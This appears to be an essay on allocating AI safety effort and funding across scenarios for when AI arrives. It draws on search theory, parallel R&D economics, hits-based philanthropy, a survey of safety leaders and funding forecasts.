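Suppose work on a future is useless until 25 people are doing it, after which the benefit grows with the square root of the number of extra people. With the same weights as before, the best total depends on the size of the field:

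| People in the field | All on one future | Two futures | Three futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.33 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| 200 | 6.61 | 7.14 | 6.89 |
| 400 | 9.68 | 10.91 | 11.11 |

A field of 100 people should put everyone on the first future, because covering all three would take 75 people just to get started. At 200 people it should cover two futures, and at 400 all three. A small field that concentrates on one future may therefore be allocating its effort correctly, but may still need to cover more futures as it grows.

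A minimum scale also makes neglect harder to interpret. The first person to work on a future that nobody else works on would achieve nothing unless 24 others followed, even though such a future seems to offer the highest return. Before moving, that person should find out whether anyone is recruiting. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. A mathematician who joins it is much less likely to be left with too few colleagues than one who starts alone.

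### Why the long shot sometimes comes first

People can sometimes try one approach, see whether it works, and then decide whether to try another, instead of dividing their effort in advance. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) found the best order in which to try the options in a simple version of this problem.

Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. She may open as many as she likes, one after another, but she keeps only the best prize. For each box she works out a number z, the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. If opening a box takes no time, z satisfies

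cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where X is the prize. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize beats z, counting it as zero when it doesn't. Pandora should open the box with the highest z first, and stop when she holds a prize bigger than the z of every box still closed.

Suppose a team needs one technique for a job and can test two, at a cost of 5 each. The first has a 20% chance of being worth 100, and the second has a 50% chance of being worth 55. Otherwise, each is worth nothing.

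- Long shot: 5 = 0.2 × (100 − z), so z = 75
- Safer technique: 5 = 0.5 × (55 − z), so z = 45

The team should test the long shot first, even though it is worth only 20 on average and the safer technique is worth 27.5. If the long shot succeeds, which happens 20% of the time, the team can stop and save the second fee. If the team started with the safer technique, it would want to test the long shot whatever the result, so it would always pay both fees. After fees, starting with the long shot is worth 33 on average, and starting with the safer technique is worth 32.

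The advantage is small, and if the team could run only one test, the safer technique would be much better, by 22.5 to 15. The advantage is also small in Weitzman's example of two manufacturing technologies. One is worth 55.5 by itself and the other 19.7, yet starting with the weaker one gives 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the stronger one.

The rule holds only if the prizes are independent, the searcher can go back to an earlier find, and there is time to open the boxes one by one. Some engineering choices in AI safety come close to meeting these conditions. For example, inspectors might need one tamper-proof monitor for data centres and have four designs to choose from, each of which engineers could test in a few weeks. Or a company might be looking for one reliable detector for a known fault in its current model.

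The choice between projects A, B and C doesn't meet the conditions, because their benefits add up, so nobody has to discard two of them, and because A does good while other work continues. Weitzman says that starting with a cheap, low-risk project can be best if it brings benefits during the search. He also expects a firm time limit to favour less risky options. Both points support doing A before C, the order that did best in the earlier examples.

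His formula can include a chance that the search ends in an accident that wipes out the rewards. If AI might arrive during the long shot's test and make both techniques useless, the team should start with the safer one once that chance is above about 11%. (This assumes that testing the safer technique takes almost no time.)

Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without looking inside, and finds that this may change both the order of search and when to stop. A company in a hurry might similarly adopt a safety technique without testing it first. When one test also gives information about the others, a similar rule is still best for many kinds of learning, as Adam (1999) shows in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*.

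### Running several approaches at once

When delay is harmful, it can be better to run the tests side by side. The economist Richard Nelson studied this for the US Air Force, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's 1961 example.

The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one design, a good one if it has found any. The last column adds $1 million for each month, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

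| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| 2 at once | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| 3 at once | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| 4 at once | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 | $146.1m |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. If delay is counted as a cost, three are best. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest strategy if delay costs nothing, but also the slowest.

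*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) lists the conditions that most clearly favour parallel work: the advance is large, it is quite uncertain which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI safety often meets the first two. The third is harder to meet because a prototype is useful only if it reveals which design is good. Engineers can test a monitor in weeks, but even a 20-month trial may not show whether an alignment theory will work on AI far more capable than today's.

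If each approach is very unlikely to succeed, a field needs many of them. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest schedule over six periods begins with 6 projects and rises to 17, for a total of 60 if none succeeds earlier. That calculation assumes the projects are independent. If all 60 were theories that depended on AI arriving late, and the chance of that was 25%, the chance of a useful success would be only about 24%. More such theories could not raise it above 25%, so the field would also need projects that work if AI arrives early.

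The most famous real case is the Manhattan Project. According to Scherer, the US government first supported five ways of producing the material for an atomic bomb. In May 1942 it expected each to cost about $100 million, and it took four into production.

Officials could not have picked the winner in advance, since their rankings of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they thought gaseous diffusion and centrifuges were the most promising. Gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation, produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Centrifuges proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the planned factory in November 1942. Decades later, poorer countries came to prefer centrifuges, so the method that failed during the war was right for a different future. The project also pursued two bomb designs to the end of the war, and both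 worked.

The US government did something similar with Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. It committed well over $10 billion and backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies. Much of the manufacturing was under way before trials had shown which ones worked. US regulators authorised two that December, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two.

These cases show that a sponsor can be right to fund several projects that end up failing. They are weaker evidence that parallel work usually succeeds, because people remember successes more than failures. Both programmes had a clear test of success and a government willing to pay almost anything to save a few months. AI safety has neither at present, although delay may be just as harmful.

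### Funding work that will probably fail

Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to charity in *Hits-based giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. In his example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded the early work on the contraceptive pill. He conceded that survivorship bias might be a problem, since nobody knows how many failures there were for each success, but he thought he hadn't drawn his examples from a very large pool.

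He also warned that a funder looking for such hits has to give up some normally sensible habits, such as demanding strong evidence or following expert opinion. Other people have probably already funded the ideas that have strong evidence and expert support. This is a good argument for looking at unpopular ideas, but giving up those habits removes some of the usual protection against bad ones. To replace them, Karnofsky proposed studying a field deeply and considering how much damage a project could do if it was misguided.

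A funder with many long shots can be fairly confident that something will work. With 20 independent grants that each have a 10% chance, the probability of at least one success is 88%. Spreading money across many such grants makes the total result steadier, but it raises the average result only if returns diminish, so that the twentieth grant for one purpose would do less than the first grant for another.

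The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is a little more cautious. It says the organisation's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer safer grants. In Karnofsky's example, if the long shot's true chance of success were 8% instead of 10%, it would prevent 400 deaths on average, and the safe grant would be better.

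Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments. Its work on gene drives against malaria has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness spending it argued for after Covid was never authorised. Its successes include its support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory, which built tools that helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024.

The organisation uses a "bar for impact", the lowest expected return that justifies a grant. If the staff who fund urgent monitoring and the staff who fund slow theory both stop at the same bar, the last dollar spent in each area has the same expected value, and nobody has to work out the ideal split. This only works if both groups are equally optimistic. If the theory staff's estimates are 30% more inflated, theory will get too much money.

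### How does the field divide its effort now?

Ord suspects that people in AI safety lean too far towards early arrival, while Levin, in his Multiplier post, thought the division might be about right. Neither had a count of how effort is divided, and Ord says the full portfolio is hard to know.

Even a perfect count wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the right split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Levin compared the field with his leverage-adjusted weights, which put 44% on the years before 2029. Those weights are the right shares of effort if returns are logarithmic. If returns follow a square root, the right share for the years before 2029 rises to about 63%. A field that spent 55% of its effort on that period would be doing too much early work under logarithmic returns and too little under square-root returns.

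Public advice favours urgency. In October 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, told staff at AI companies to move immediately if their current project wasn't their best opportunity, and at the end of November it published an article urging readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety. But advisers direct people to where they want more of them, which may be where they think there are too few.

The organisers of a summit in February asked a more direct question. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), 59 people who attended said whether various risks should get more or less of the community's resources. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the average answers were:

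- +0.78 for people using AI to seize power
- +0.51 for making the future better in other ways
- −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI

The last result came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI. This fits the earlier argument that work to prevent takeover has more leverage if AI arrives early, and work to improve the future has more if it arrives late.

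When respondents chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy came near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Respondents who didn't choose a kind of work may have thought it was unimportant or already had enough resources, so we can't infer from their answers how resources are currently divided.

One critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also suspected that some respondents had assumed a growing budget and others a fixed one, where more for one risk means less for another. That would make the slightly negative score for misaligned AI hard to interpret.

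Other sources count money or people, but they sort them differently. The funder bulletin sorts by funder, while Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts technical work by research agenda. The review also puts safety teams at less than 5% of the staff at each large AI company it lists. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) follows 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 and finds that money and researchers' attention rarely match, and that one often trails the other by years. Counting grants could therefore show a different division of effort than counting researchers.

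Turning any of these figures into shares for each future would take another step, because most projects help in more than one future. On the earlier estimates, A gets 59% of its expected impact from early arrival, 36% from the middle future and 5% from late arrival. Counting all of A's staff under early arrival would overstate how much the field was betting on that future.

Individual grants at least show that funders haven't put all their money into one kind of work. Redwood Research, whose methods suit an AI company that is careless and short of time, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, has about $34 million for independent research in fields from cryptography to economics. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI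 alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI contributed to the fund in part to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

### Money that depends on the future

The amount of money available will also differ between futures. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. When Stan reported this in September, the forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

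A sudden increase in funding could run into diminishing returns quickly. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which favour similar tactics. If newly rich donors give all their money to these groups, the spending could provoke opponents and make candidates avoid the subject, so the last million dollars might do harm. Leicht wants people to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. That work would have to start early because new organisations need to reach a minimum size.

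The opposite danger is a crash. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Many safety funders own shares in these companies or depend on people who do, so a crash would also shrink their money.

Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money would be worth much less in a future where AI had stalled. That is possible, but with logarithmic returns, an 80% drop in total spending makes an extra dollar do five times as much good. A dollar would therefore be worth less after such a crash only if the crash also cut the importance of the work by more than 80%.

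A crash in AI shares would probably make it more likely that AI arrives late, and would leave donors poorer just when work on that scenario needed their support. This complicates Forethought's advice that donors should focus on AI arriving around 2035. Donors who want to fund this work should probably sell some of their AI shares while they are still valuable.
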